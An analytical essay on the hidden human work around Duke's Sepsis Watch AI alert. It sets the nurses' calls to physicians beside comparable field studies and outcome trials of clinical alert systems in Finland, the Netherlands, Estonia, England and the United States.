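Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they avoided calling physicians just before a shift change. A physician about to go home is busy handing over patients, and one who has just arrived doesn't know them yet. According to a report from the research institute Data & Society, nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules to time their calls. Their training covered sepsis and the application, but not how to time calls.

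Sometimes the physician could not come to the phone. One nurse gave the example of an attending who was running a resuscitation and could not be reached for "an hour or two". If the patient had a black card and so already met Duke's sepsis criteria, that delay might use up a third to two thirds of the three hours allowed for the first part of the sepsis bundle. Most of the nurses said they had little trouble getting through. But physicians are hardest to reach when the department is busiest, which is also when they are most likely to overlook a patient.

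Nurses often grouped several patients from the same area of the emergency department into one call instead of phoning about each card separately. This interrupted the physician less often, but it could delay the call about the first patient in the group. If cards for the same area turned red at 2:00, 2:20 and 2:45 and the nurse phoned at 2:50, the physician would hear about the first patient 50 minutes later than under the written rule.

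Accounts differ on how far the grouping went. Hao writes that the nurses decided to call only once a day, about several high-risk patients, when physicians were least busy. Taken literally, this means a patient whose card turned red just after the day's call would have waited almost 24 hours, which would have defeated the tool's purpose. Sandhu and colleagues' version is more credible because it came directly from the nurses and fits a workflow with deadlines of three and six hours. Hao may have simplified a practice of calling each physician as seldom as possible.

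One nurse gave Sandhu and colleagues a sample call to a physician. The nurse introduces herself or himself by name, says the call is from Sepsis Watch and asks how the physician is. The nurse then gives the patient's name and room and says the patient has come up as high risk. After mentioning that the patient came in with a cough and that the physician has already ordered a lactate test and antibiotics, the nurse asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?"

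This opening is carefully built and takes perhaps 20 seconds. The nurse explained that the chart details are there to show that "this is not like, a cold call". Mentioning the lactate test gives the physician credit for work already done. The closing question leaves the diagnosis to the physician, but it is also hard to hang up without answering it. If the nurse had said "I think this patient is septic", the physician could have objected that the nurse was overstepping and never discussed the patient.

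Some nurses used pleasantries such as "how are you" or "is this a good time to call" to find out how busy the physician was before going on. Data & Society describes nurses asking physicians how they were to gauge their mood. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, told WIRED that much of the work was "figuring out the interpersonal communication". The nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed agreed on being brief, direct and polite.

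Tactful calls like these are mostly what Henke and Sims call repair as maintenance. A Data & Society essay on the project emphasizes change instead, arguing that repair "is not about recovering a status quo" but about creating new practices and possibilities. McNealy (2020) quotes the essay in *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, a message to a mailing list about maintenance.

### Translating: "why is this patient high risk?"

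Physicians often wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient, particularly one who didn't look septic, but the nurses could not tell them. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Sarro told WIRED. Another nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that the model put patients into colour categories and the nurse worked from those.

Before the launch, the builders gave Elish other reasons, besides the shared treatment bundle, for the model's lack of explanations. They argued that the human body is itself a black box and that nobody fully understands what causes sepsis. They said physicians would trust the model if rigorous testing showed that it worked and people they knew vouched for it. This is a good argument about treatment, but a physician also has to decide whether a particular patient needs treating, and the shared bundle doesn't help with that decision. After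 the pilot, Sendak and colleagues came to a similar view, concluding that clinical decisions need explanation even though model outputs don't, and that connecting the two takes "significant labor".

At Duke, nurses did most of that labour, relying mainly on the chart. When an alert marked a patient as high risk, Sarro and others looked for reasons that would withstand a physician's questions. "We would gather more information to arm ourselves for that phone call," Sarro said. If the physician asked why the patient was high risk, the nurse might cite a rising heart rate, a recent operation and a borderline lactate result.

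Those are reasons to worry about the patient, but the score may have come mostly from something else, such as a drug order. Giving the physician these reasons in place of the model's usually does no harm, and it may help, since the physician can check a heart rate but not a neural network. The danger is in a false alarm, because signs of sepsis are so common that a nurse who looks for them in a sick person's chart will usually find some. The physician then receives a weak alert with a persuasive case attached. The interviews don't show whether nurses looked equally hard for evidence against the alert.

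Without an official explanation, staff also made up their own. Elish found that one nurse believed the system searched medical records for keywords, which it does not do. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it, saying it was probably smarter than clinicians. The nurse might discount an alert after finding no suspicious words in the notes, or give the notes less weight, believing the model had already read them. The doctor's colleagues might stop checking the system's output altogether. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told WIRED that findings like these were more eye-opening and concerning than expected. The team changed its training and documentation after feedback from the nurses.

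Nurses also had to explain to physicians that the alerts were predictions. Physicians would see stable vital signs and no reason to treat. One nurse complained to Sandhu and colleagues that this missed the point, which was to act before the patient became unstable. The nurse had understood the tool correctly. But only about one in five of the model's high-risk alerts was right, so a physician who declined to treat a stable patient with a red card would usually have been right too. To describe the alert accurately, a nurse would have had to say that sepsis was unlikely but still worth a second look, which is hard to explain by phone to a busy physician the nurse doesn't know.

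Before the launch, Elish recorded a nurse saying, "Your numbers are only as good as the one who's interpreting them." The same nurse expected such tools to be more useful to new nurses than to experienced ones. The RRT nurses who later used Sepsis Watch disagreed, at least about their own role. They thought the role required clinical judgment, knowledge of sepsis and critical care experience. A nurse unfamiliar with sepsis, they thought, might rely too heavily on the model. One of them, though, thought a nurse with a good background in general medicine could do the job without being on a rapid response team.

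### Disagreement and follow-up

If the physician was not worried about sepsis, the nurse generally dropped the matter. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues, "I don't try to argue with them," explaining that the physician knew the patient while the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Another thought that pressing a physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well", and that it might be different if the nurses were physically in the emergency department and knew the people there.

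The first nurse deferred because the physician had better information, the second because of rank and unfamiliarity. Deferring is reasonable when the physician has examined the patient and has a good alternative explanation, and most red cards were false alarms. But sometimes the physician is tired or hurried, or has handed the patient to a resident and not gone back. A nurse who has just read the whole chart may then know more than the physician, at least about the last hour's results. If the nurse still deferred, nothing further happened until the patient got worse or somebody else noticed.

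The nurses' deference to physicians had limits, though. Every call had to end with the physician placing the patient in one of the tool's categories. One physician recalled that these were unwieldy at first, because it was not obvious what it meant to put someone on the sepsis bundle, to keep watching, or to say that the patient's illness was not sepsis. Over time, this physician said, the nurses became more comfortable "guiding us to an answer". A nurse who would never contradict a physician could still keep the case open by asking whether it might be worth watching the patient a little longer.

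The researchers recorded much less about how nurses followed up on the bundle than about the first call, although Duke's clinicians had blamed most failures in sepsis care on poor follow-up. Sandhu and colleagues mention that the nurses made the treating staff more accountable for finishing the bundle, but don't describe how a nurse chased a late antibiotic or how often this was necessary. Reminding someone of a task they have already agreed to may be easier than raising a diagnosis, and so may have given people less to talk about in an interview.

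### Emotional labour, lawsuits and pride

Emotional labour is the effort of managing one's own feelings and other people's as part of a job. According to Data & Society, the nurses did this work when they communicated risk scores to doctors, staying friendly with people who were often indifferent and sometimes suspicious. A nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that the calls were "very difficult" at first because physicians did not understand what Sepsis Watch was. They would ask who was calling, what the caller was doing, and whether it had to do with a lawsuit.

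Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that physicians had said they feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. The worry is rational, because a physician who misses sepsis with no warning can say that the signs were unclear, but that is harder to say after a nurse has phoned to point out the risk. The fear gives physicians a reason to resent the calls, and to treat patients who probably don't need it, just to be safe. Sandhu and colleagues give no example of an actual suit or of unnecessary treatment, and they say that relations improved over time.

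*Repairing Innovation* links the neglect of such work to gender. In a passage that Data & Society quotes, Elish and Watkins argue that when people value only the work of starting and theorising about AI, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", they fail to see the daily work that makes it function. At Duke, the nurses' work was overlooked more than the nurses themselves. The builders involved RRT nurses in the design and have praised them in print, but the project's weekly reports did not measure the nurses' phone calls.

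The nurses liked the role much more than this might suggest. Sandhu and colleagues found that they took pride in it and enjoyed the investigative and diagnostic side. One called it "a totally new job title" and welcomed the responsibility of being a second check on the model. Another preferred it to walking around the unit turning, lifting and cleaning patients and "putting out fires", because it allowed the nurse to step back and think in a different way. Somebody else had to do the turning and lifting in the meantime.

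One nurse recommended recruiting people who wanted the job instead of making it compulsory, with support from management and regular news of results. That suggests some colleagues were less keen on the job, and they would have been the least likely to volunteer for an interview.

### The physicians' side

For the physicians, each call was an interruption. One described "a random call at a random time" as completely disruptive, and even less helpful when it brought no new information. The nurses had tried hard not to call at random, but a nurse several floors away could avoid the shift change and still call while a physician was sewing up a wound.

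The complaint about old information had some basis. A physician claimed that they got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour after every blood culture order, and concluded that the algorithm gave cultures too much weight. The more likely cause is Duke's sepsis criteria, which include a blood culture order, so placing one can turn a patient's card black regardless of the model's prediction.

Yet the same physician added that the order meant "I was thinking about infection but I wasn't worried enough" to pursue the full sepsis bundle. Duke's clinicians were worried about this sort of patient, whose physician has suspected an infection and started the work-up but not finished it. The physician learns nothing new about the diagnosis from a call about such a patient, but the call might still prompt the antibiotic. Physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that it was hard to time a call perfectly, because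 it had to come after the attending had evaluated the patient but before the attending had diagnosed sepsis or completed the bundle. In a good emergency department, that interval may be short.

Physicians also reported missed cases. One had at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. The model may have failed to flag them. The nurse may also have been waiting for data or unable to get through, a colleague may have taken the call, or the patients may have met the physician's idea of sepsis but not Duke's definition. All of these look the same to physicians, who would naturally blame the tool for each of them.

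The attending had the further burden of passing on the message. The RRT nurse phoned only the attending, but a resident might be writing the orders while a bedside nurse gave the drugs, and in a busy department the three might not cross paths for some time. One physician said that having to track both of them down would interfere with the department's flow. Phoning one person kept the procedure simple but left some of the articulation work to the attending.

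Some of the difference between the two groups' opinions probably comes from which patients each group saw. One nurse said that the model was very good at identifying septic patients, and that many patients who came to the nurse's own intensive care unit from the emergency department had come up on Sepsis Watch. But only the sickest patients reach intensive care. Patients flagged by mistake went home or to an ordinary ward, where the nurse would not see them again, while the emergency physicians dealt with every false alarm.

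The project team also gave nurses figures on the programme's success. Several physicians said they would trust the model more if somebody told them about cases they had missed and the model had caught. The governance committee reviewed individual cases every month and meant to pass the lessons on to the emergency physicians, but these evidently had not reached everyone. The physicians' request was predictable, because Elish had noted before the launch that front-line clinicians find specific cases more convincing than statistics.

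Although physicians complained about the calls, they preferred them to pop-ups. They said pop-ups slowed them down and were easy to ignore, while a human voice got their attention at once and caused less alarm fatigue. Some said that even when they did not trust an alert, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. One described waiting for the phone to ring and "imagining the Sepsis Watch people upstairs like, looking down on me", and thought this was partly good because it kept people vigilant.

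Elish and Watkins wonder whether this vigilance, more than the model's alerts, explains the better sepsis care that hospital managers believed they were seeing. If so, regular calls from a nurse working from a much simpler list of patients might have achieved a good part of the benefit. The researchers cannot tell from their fieldwork, because every call they heard about was made by a nurse using the model.

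One physician compared the RRT nurse to an air traffic controller, who takes in all the information and calls it out to the right people, but expected to need a nurse in this role only "until we figure out a way to do it through the computer interface".

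## Field studies of similar work in other hospitals and with other tools

In many other hospitals and clinics, software already does what this Duke physician expected, sending alerts, scores or reminders straight to the people who must act on them. Researchers who watched these tools in use usually found that someone was still doing extra work, though the work was often different and sometimes fell to physicians.

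### A Finnish robot and its human assistants

A regional health organisation in Finland bought a software robot to send reminders that its staff had been sending by hand. Alastalo and Lehto describe what followed in *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, part of a special issue of Science & Technology Studies (2025). The robot is only a comparison for hospital AI, since it worked in primary care and followed fixed rules. The organisation chose fixed rules because it was wary of the legal risks of machine learning. But the fieldwork was unusually long. Over two and a half years, the researchers observed more than 70 weekly meetings of a team that checks the quality of patient data, and carried out 15 interviews.

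The robot's one small task was to email each doctor or nurse who had left a gap or an error in a patient's record. The email, sent every Sunday, gave the number of errors and asked for corrections. The state uses these records to decide the organisation's funding. Managers hoped the robot would reduce the workload of the data team and the "main users", who help their colleagues with the record system.

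Sometimes the robot stopped sending emails, and the team called these outages its "vacations". Nobody got a warning, and one outage went unnoticed for weeks while the team's leader was on holiday. During outages, staff sent the reminders themselves and answered colleagues who asked where the emails had gone.

Most of the extra work, however, arose while the robot was working as intended. The organisation interpreted data protection law as barring a robot run by an outside company from handling patients' details, so the robot's emails could not link to the faulty entries. Recipients had to look up their errors in a separate list and then find the right record, and they often wrote to the data team or a main user for help. One main user described the job as being the "robot's robot". Under national guidelines, only the professional responsible for an entry could correct it, and temporary doctors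 had sometimes left by the time anyone found the mistake.

Like the Duke nurses, the robot had no authority over physicians. When staff ignored its emails, the data team's leader wrote a sterner letter in the robot's name, after asking two top managers to approve it. One supervisor of doctors refused to correct any errors, citing a lack of time and no wish to learn how. The team saw no significant fall in the number of errors, and in June 2024 its leader called the robot a burden. Managers viewed the robot more favorably because it had at least got people talking about accurate records.

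Managers had expected the robot to reduce the data team's work and had not planned for staff to assist it. Some main users had guessed what would happen and decided from the start to keep sending monthly lists of errors. Alastalo and Lehto call the robot a "human-assisted technology" and prefer "friction" to "breakdown" for most of its troubles, which continued even when nothing was broken. Sending the reminders by hand during an outage was repair, while explaining the emails was articulation work. The organisation could tolerate an outage of several weeks only because no patient's treatment depended on the emails.

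### Physicians who do the repair themselves

In *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, from the same special issue, Ruckenstein studies extra work that fell on physicians using Apotti, a records platform that Helsinki's hospital district and nearby municipalities built from software by the American company Epic. This study is also a comparison, because Apotti is not an AI tool as such. The first hospital began using Apotti in November 2018. In a 2021 survey, fewer than 10% of physicians in the region agreed that information systems help improve the quality of care, down from 44% before Apotti.

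Ruckenstein's project held four workshops with 25 physicians in March 2023. One physician described opening entries one at a time, including a nurse's note about a changed diaper, to find a cardiologist's treatment instructions. Another, who helped colleagues with Apotti, hid the tabs they didn't need, since their unit used only four of twenty, and hoped the next update would not undo the work. Physicians also sent requests to the support staff, and some waited more than a year for an answer. Two years after one group made a set of proposals, one had been carried out, and a location code of about 15 digits that never changes is now filled in automatically on death certificates.

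Ruckenstein calls this work "repair that fails to repair", because the physicians had to repeat the same fixes and the underlying faults remained. Ruckenstein deliberately avoids the term "articulation work", which suggests that the effort gets things back on track, when much of it did not. The physician who finds the cardiologist's instructions may well prevent harm, but the danger of missing them comes partly from the platform, so counting such rescues would make a bad system look safe.

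The workshops probably overstate the discontent. The physicians volunteered, and 18 of the 24 whose answers survive held a negative view of Apotti beforehand. Ruckenstein invited known supporters, but many promised to come and then did not. One explained afterwards that people who like the platform are tired of hearing about its faults. Some physicians said they now saw seven patients a day instead of nine, but had no official figures.

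Apotti's planners had provided for the work of adapting the software. Hundreds of professionals helped to prepare the platform, and some had support roles that took up 10% to 50% of their time. The planners had not provided for the hours that other physicians spent searching for information. In 2020 the managing director of the company that runs Apotti told critics that the benefits might take years to appear.

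Physicians in the Netherlands also do the checking themselves, with tools that do use AI. *Redefining intelligence*, by the anthropologist van Voorst (2025), draws on interviews, informal conversations and observation in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals. One Dutch dermatologist used an algorithm that estimates skin cancer risk from photographs of moles. It rarely misses a cancer but often raises false alarms. Its engineers had praised its clear guidance in round numbers and colours, but the dermatologist paid attention only to extremely high numbers, and said of such an alarm, "that is when my work truly begins". Looking at one alarming photograph, the dermatologist zoomed in, decided something was off, and wanted to see the patient before doing anything else.

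This is vetting, as at Duke, but the person who vets the alarm also decides what to do about it, so nobody has to choose a good moment to phone or find a tactful opening. The disadvantage is that physicians can overrule the algorithm without giving reasons. None of them could explain how they knew when to do so, and one said, "You just know." At Duke, a nurse had to put the reasons for concern into words, which gave a second person the chance to reject them. Van Voorst did not test whether the dermatologists' intuitions were right. Van Voorst also describes physicians and algorithms as adjusting to each other, but the study's examples show only the physicians adjusting.

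The most experienced staff may spend the most time checking an AI tool's output. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics assessed patients with and without a tool that estimates risk. Junior clinicians used it to structure and speed up their analysis, while senior ones spent extra time verifying and criticising its output. Yet participants overall reported a lower mental workload with the tool on a standard questionnaire. The researchers suggest this is because the tool spared them the slow work of gathering data by hand. If so, physicians can do more checking without feeling more burdened, at least in a test, though they may have less time for it in a busy clinic.

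### An Estonian laboratory where nobody seemed to check

Van Voorst found the opposite of the Dutch habits in an Estonian laboratory. Physicians and researchers there used AI to search blood samples for patterns behind rare diseases. The laboratory is a comparison case because its results led to research and not directly to a patient's treatment. Everyone van Voorst interviewed agreed that a human should oversee the AI, but none of them knew how it reached its results. The head of the department laughed at the idea that it might be wrong and said, "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" Those interviewed treated its output as a starting point for articles and grant applications.

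Van Voorst attended only one brief meeting about results, so some checking may have gone unobserved, and the study does not claim that the algorithm made errors. But the algorithm's users seemed to have forgotten that a pharmaceutical company had funded the programmer and asked for an algorithm that could detect certain diseases, for which the company had or was developing drugs. Even if the staff had checked every result, they might not have noticed which diseases the algorithm was not built to detect.

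The staff may also have been confident because they had no earlier way of doing the job to compare the AI with, since it searched more data than any person could. A Duke nurse, by contrast, could open the patient's chart, and a dermatologist could look at the mole.

### Clerks, nursing assistants and data staff

*A quality of mercy is not trained* (Bhardwaj and Faraj, 2025) shows how much work a tool can leave for people to do before it is switched on. A Canadian university hospital was developing an AI system to predict how long operations would take and to propose schedules for its operating rooms. To compare the designers' idea of scheduling with the clerks' actual work, Bhardwaj and Faraj sat in on 23 meetings, shadowed clerks for 82 hours and carried out 36 formal interviews. In design meetings, surgeons described scheduling as following their priorities, and one said of the clerks,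 "They just fill the slots."

The clerks judged whether patients were ready for surgery, allowed for the habits of particular surgeons, and considered how a cancellation would affect each patient. One clerk knew that a certain surgeon always booked two and a half hours and took at least three and a half. The AI would learn from the codes surgeons chose for their operations, but some surgeons chose a code to get the equipment that came with it, even if the usual duration for that code was too short. The designers also included a rule giving priority to patients whose surgery the hospital had cancelled before, but it counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. A clerk recalled a man who had chartered a plane to come in and got no priority after his operation was cancelled.

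The system was still in development, so the study shows only what clerks would probably have to correct. Bhardwaj and Faraj present the clerks' discretion as a form of ethical care, and the case of the man with the plane is a good argument for it. But discretion can also be unfair. A clerk who puts a patient with a moving story ahead delays another patient whose story nobody has heard, and that patient can't appeal to a rule. The hospital could keep using the clerks' knowledge while recording the reasons for exceptions.

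Nursing assistants, who wash, dress, feed and move people, have less say over the tools they use than nurses do. Sucharitrak (2026), who works as a nursing assistant, reviewed 65 sources in *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop*. Most concern long-term care, so the review serves as a comparison for hospitals. According to the review, assistants start the recordings, supply the data and correct mistakes, but they have no authority to override the system and seldom help to design it. Few of the 33 empirical studies looked at assistants separately from other care staff, so this account is more a well-founded hypothesis than a finding. In one Swedish survey, only 52.1% of assistant nurses had received training in the technology they used.

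Generative AI may give such workers the new task of correcting drafts. Some tools draft the care note from a spoken conversation. Sucharitrak argues that this shifts the burden from writing to checking, and cites studies of American clinicians who experienced the same shift. Suppose a draft note records that a resident ate lunch, but the assistant saw the plate go back full. If the assistant doesn't read English well or can't edit the note, the error stays in the record and a nurse may later rely on it. Evaluations have mostly measured the time such tools save, and rarely the accuracy of the notes or whether assistants can revise them, so nobody yet knows how much correcting these workers do or how many errors they miss.

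Sun and colleagues use the term "efficiency illusion" for the gap between a digital system's promised efficiency and the workload nurses experience. A nurse may find information faster but then lose that time entering it twice or resuming a task after an interruption. The Finnish robot fits this description well. But eight of the 13 sources in their review are themselves reviews, and none centres on an AI tool. Most of the evidence concerns electronic records and remote care, so it applies to AI mainly by analogy.

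Data staff may do extra work long before a model produces any output. The special issue that Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala edited includes a study of French cancer registries, which doesn't involve a bedside tool. Experts at the registries fill in missing details by hand and maintain informal arrangements with the institutions that help produce the data. France's national AI strategy changed how the country governs health data, which disrupted those arrangements and increased the need for repair. A model trained on such a registry depends on this work, even if its developers don't know about it.

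### Eye screening in Thailand and sepsis alerts in England

The older field studies concern tools more like Sepsis Watch. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses used a deep learning system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork lasted eight months and was the first of its kind on nurses screening for this disease with AI.

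*Adding a human perspective to AI*, a summary in the trade magazine NZ Optics, reports that poor lighting produced photographs that were impossible to grade, which frustrated the people using the system. Bad network connections delayed screening, and some patients had to come back another day. Google's researchers also recorded concern about the time, money and travel the process might require of patients. Google had always intended nurses to use the system, but poor lighting and slow connections added to their work. These findings are easier to believe because they are unflattering to Google and come from its own researchers.

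In England, hospital outreach nurses have a role much like that of Duke's RRT nurses. For *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (2024), Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues interviewed 13 nurses and nine consultants (senior doctors) at three NHS trusts, the bodies that run English public hospitals, and carried out 12 observation sessions at two of them. The alerts used scores and screening rules rather than deep learning, so the study serves only as a comparison for AI, but the work around the alerts was similar.

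Staff checked the alerts against other information. An emergency consultant looked up the measurements behind an alert to see whether they matched the patient's condition. Outreach nurses screened referrals, some of which were inappropriate because the alert threshold was so low. One of these nurses thought too many referrals were better than missed patients. At the first trust, some participants said staff relied too heavily on the alert as a reason to refer patients, which gave the outreach team more people to assess.

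The second trust's difficulties were the most similar to Duke's. Its sepsis team was two nurses who worked office hours and had been in the job for eight or nine months. They felt that emergency staff did not always understand their role and that colleagues sometimes saw them as interfering. An outreach nurse at the trust said staff on some wards assumed they would have noticed sepsis themselves. Yet some emergency staff there wanted an outreach team around the clock to relieve their workload, and the trust planned to expand the service. The other two trusts already had nurse-led teams day and night, which Lazzarino and colleagues associate with better use of the alerts.

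Staff also had to match the record to what had happened. A consultant on the second trust's outreach team described a case in which a nurse noted that antibiotics had been given, and about an hour later the record showed the prescription at 13:30 and the dose at 13:31. The consultant inferred that staff had treated the patient promptly and updated the record afterwards. The delay could make the case appear to miss the trust's one-hour target. Sun and colleagues count such late documentation as digital articulation work. Anyone who judges an alert by recorded treatment times may therefore be measuring when staff updated the record rather than when they treated the patient.

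All three trusts ran large, well-resourced university hospitals. No junior doctors took part, partly because the interviews coincided with their strikes, though the participants thought junior staff benefited most from the alerts.

### A sepsis tool with no nurse in between

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) comes closest to testing the Duke physician's prediction. It uses machine learning to detect sepsis and alerts physicians and nurses in the EHR, with no dedicated nurse to relay the alerts. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The interviews ran from October 2018 to April 2019, overlapping with those at Duke.

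These clinicians reported little of the trouble that Duke's nurses had. They all preferred TREWS to the hospital's old rule-based pop-up, and several described it as a second pair of eyes. Physicians still did some vetting, comparing alerts with what they saw at the bedside, but the designers had made this an explicit task. After each alert, the physician had to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information came in. In later data from five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

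TREWS probably had a smoother reception partly because its developers, after feedback from clinicians, delayed alerts until the patient had a sign of a failing organ. The physician could then see the problem, whereas Duke's nurses often had to defend a prediction about a patient who looked stable. However, the delay gives clinicians less advance warning.

The deployment team also did much of the work that nurses did at Duke. Its members attended staff meetings, explained the tool to individual users and answered questions sent through a feedback button. Clinicians could also have the alerts adjusted to suit their patients. The tool starred the measurements that had contributed most to each alert, but this feature probably mattered less, because clinicians had little time for such features and did not think that understanding the logic of a particular alert would change their decisions.

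The absence of complaints has other possible explanations. The research team included developers of TREWS and listed a company, Bayesian Health, among its affiliations. The interviews concentrated on trust and the role of machine learning in diagnosis, so a nurse who spent part of each shift reminding physicians to fill in the evaluation might not have thought to mention it.

### What recurs, and what is peculiar to Duke

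| Study | Who did the extra work | Had anyone planned for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alastalo and Lehto (comparison) | Data staff and main users | No, managers expected the robot to save work |
| Ruckenstein (comparison) | Physicians | In part, through support roles |
| Van Voorst, Netherlands | Physicians | In part, since the final decision was theirs |
| Van Voorst, Estonia (comparison) | Nobody, as far as van Voorst could see | In principle, but staff named no overseer |
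| Bhardwaj and Faraj | Clerks, if the hospital adopts the tool | No, the design aimed to remove their discretion |
| Beede and colleagues | Nurses | In part, as the intended users |
| Lazzarino and colleagues (comparison) | Outreach nurses and emergency staff | Largely, through outreach teams |
| Henry and colleagues | Physicians, nurses and the deployment team | Yes, for evaluating alerts and supporting users |

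The most widespread practice is checking a tool's output against information the tool lacks, such as the patient's appearance or a surgeon's known habits. Staff in different countries and professions do this with different tools, so it is unlikely to be a product of Duke's workflow. Persuading people to respond is less common. It was prominent in Finland and at the second English trust, where the person or robot delivering the message had no authority over the recipients. It was largely absent where the alert went directly to the physician who would decide, as with the Dutch algorithms.

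Duke's nurses phoned strangers about patients they had not seen, and only the nurses could see the tool. English outreach nurses could go to the ward, and physicians using TREWS could see the alert themselves. Much of the tact that Elish and Watkins admired was therefore a response to the workflow Duke chose, and another hospital might need less of it. But a hospital that sends alerts directly needs another way to stop physicians from ignoring them.

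These studies can't show how common hidden work is across hospitals. Researchers interested in repair tend to choose places where something needs repairing, and most other research on these tools has not looked at the users. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier studies of Epic's sepsis tool for concentrating on accuracy and overlooking users.

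Without an intermediary, the checking falls to physicians, who have little time but can examine the patient. This seems to have worked tolerably well with TREWS and in the Dutch hospitals, but badly with Apotti, where physicians had to compensate for faults they could not fix. A lack of visible repair is harder to interpret. The TREWS clinicians and the Estonian researchers were both content with their tools, but the TREWS clinicians recorded a judgment on nearly nine in ten alerts, while nobody in the Estonian laboratory described checking a result.

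## Outcome studies of alerts with and without a nurse in between

Nobody appears to have sent the same alert to an intermediary nurse for some patients and straight to the treating staff for others. Researchers have compared an alert with no alert, or the months after an alert's launch with the months before. The studies vary so much that *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of prediction models in clinical use, did not pool their results.

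### Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis came closest to varying who received the alert, because it ran two randomised trials of similar alerts and sent them to different nurses in each. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (Bailey and colleagues, 2013), an algorithm looked for patients on eight general wards who were likely to need intensive care. Between 2007 and 2011, it sent a text page about each of them to the ward's nurse manager. Wards alternated between having the alerts and going without. The alerts did not demonstrably improve patients' outcomes.

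In the later trial, *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) sent the alerts to the mobile phone of a rapid response team (RRT) nurse who had no other clinical duties and was told to respond within 20 minutes. In four months of 2013, 571 patients triggered an alert. A computer randomly assigned 286 of them to the group whose alerts reached the nurse, and hid the alerts about the other 285 from all clinical staff.

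Again, the alerts made no clear difference to the main outcomes. In the alert group, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care and 7.3% died, compared with 18.2% and 7.7% of the other patients. Patients in the alert group left hospital about a day earlier on average, but this was one of seven outcomes and could easily be due to chance. They were also less likely to get new antibiotics (32.2% compared with 42.5%), which could mean that the nurses prevented unnecessary prescriptions or that some patients missed a drug they needed.

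The trial is weak evidence against intermediary nurses, mainly because it was small. Its results are compatible with the alerts halving the odds of death or raising them by three quarters. Reliably detecting a 16% reduction in deaths would have required about 6,800 patients in each group.

The two groups also received similar care. Ward staff could still call the rapid response team about any patient, and they had become used to doing so. Calls rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. The team's nurse phoned the treating physician about 28.7% of the alert group and 19.6% of the others, so the alerts led to a call for only about nine more patients in every hundred. The alerts typically came 27 hours before a transfer to intensive care, so a nurse who arrived within 20 minutes may have found nothing to act on yet.

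The alerts were also less accurate than the hospital had expected, with only about 18% of flagged patients needing intensive care instead of 40%. *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, a commentary on the alerts, concludes that they took up staff time without adding to the existing rapid response system, and that only a better alert would improve outcomes.

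We can't attribute the difference between the two trials to the change of recipient, because the trials took place in different years and the hospital created the dedicated RRT post only in 2012. But changing the recipient clearly did not turn an ineffective alert into one with a large effect.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The best evidence for having a nurse in between comes from Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its Advance Alert Monitor, which calculates every hour how likely each ward patient is to die or need intensive care unexpectedly. It raises an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients.

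At Kaiser, hospital staff do not see the alert. A nurse working remotely reads the patient's chart and contacts the RRT nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and phones the physician. The physician may start a rescue protocol, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse keeps checking whether everyone follows the programme's standards. Kaiser therefore uses two nurses where Duke used one, and the nurse who phones the physician has seen the patient.

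Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers retrospectively calculated the score for patients at hospitals that did not yet have the programme, to compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the patients with the programme died, compared with 20.4% of those without it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), a 16% lower risk of death.

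The benefit is large, but the study does not show what caused it. The comparison patients had no alerts, so the result reflects the combined effect of the model, both nurses, the staff training, the rescue protocol and the palliative care consultations. Hospitals with the programme also had RRT nurses on duty around the clock without patients of their own. Kaiser Permanente (2020) itself credits workflow and close collaboration among staff as well as the electronic tools.

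Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in treatments, vital-sign measurements or decisions about resuscitation, although one would expect the nurses' calls to have changed patients' treatment if they saved lives. They could not determine exactly what clinicians did after each alert or when, so the calls may have had effects that do not appear in the records. They also could not rule out a general change in the hospitals' culture. But deaths among patients who never triggered an alert hardly changed (relative risk 0.97), and a general improvement should have helped those patients too.

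### Sepsis Watch's missing results

A search found no published outcome results from Duke's Sepsis Watch study. The trial registration (NCT03655626), as republished by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists the study as completed, with 32,003 patients. An undated page from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes the evaluation of clinical outcomes as "underway". The study had no control group, so any results would have to rest on a comparison with earlier patients.

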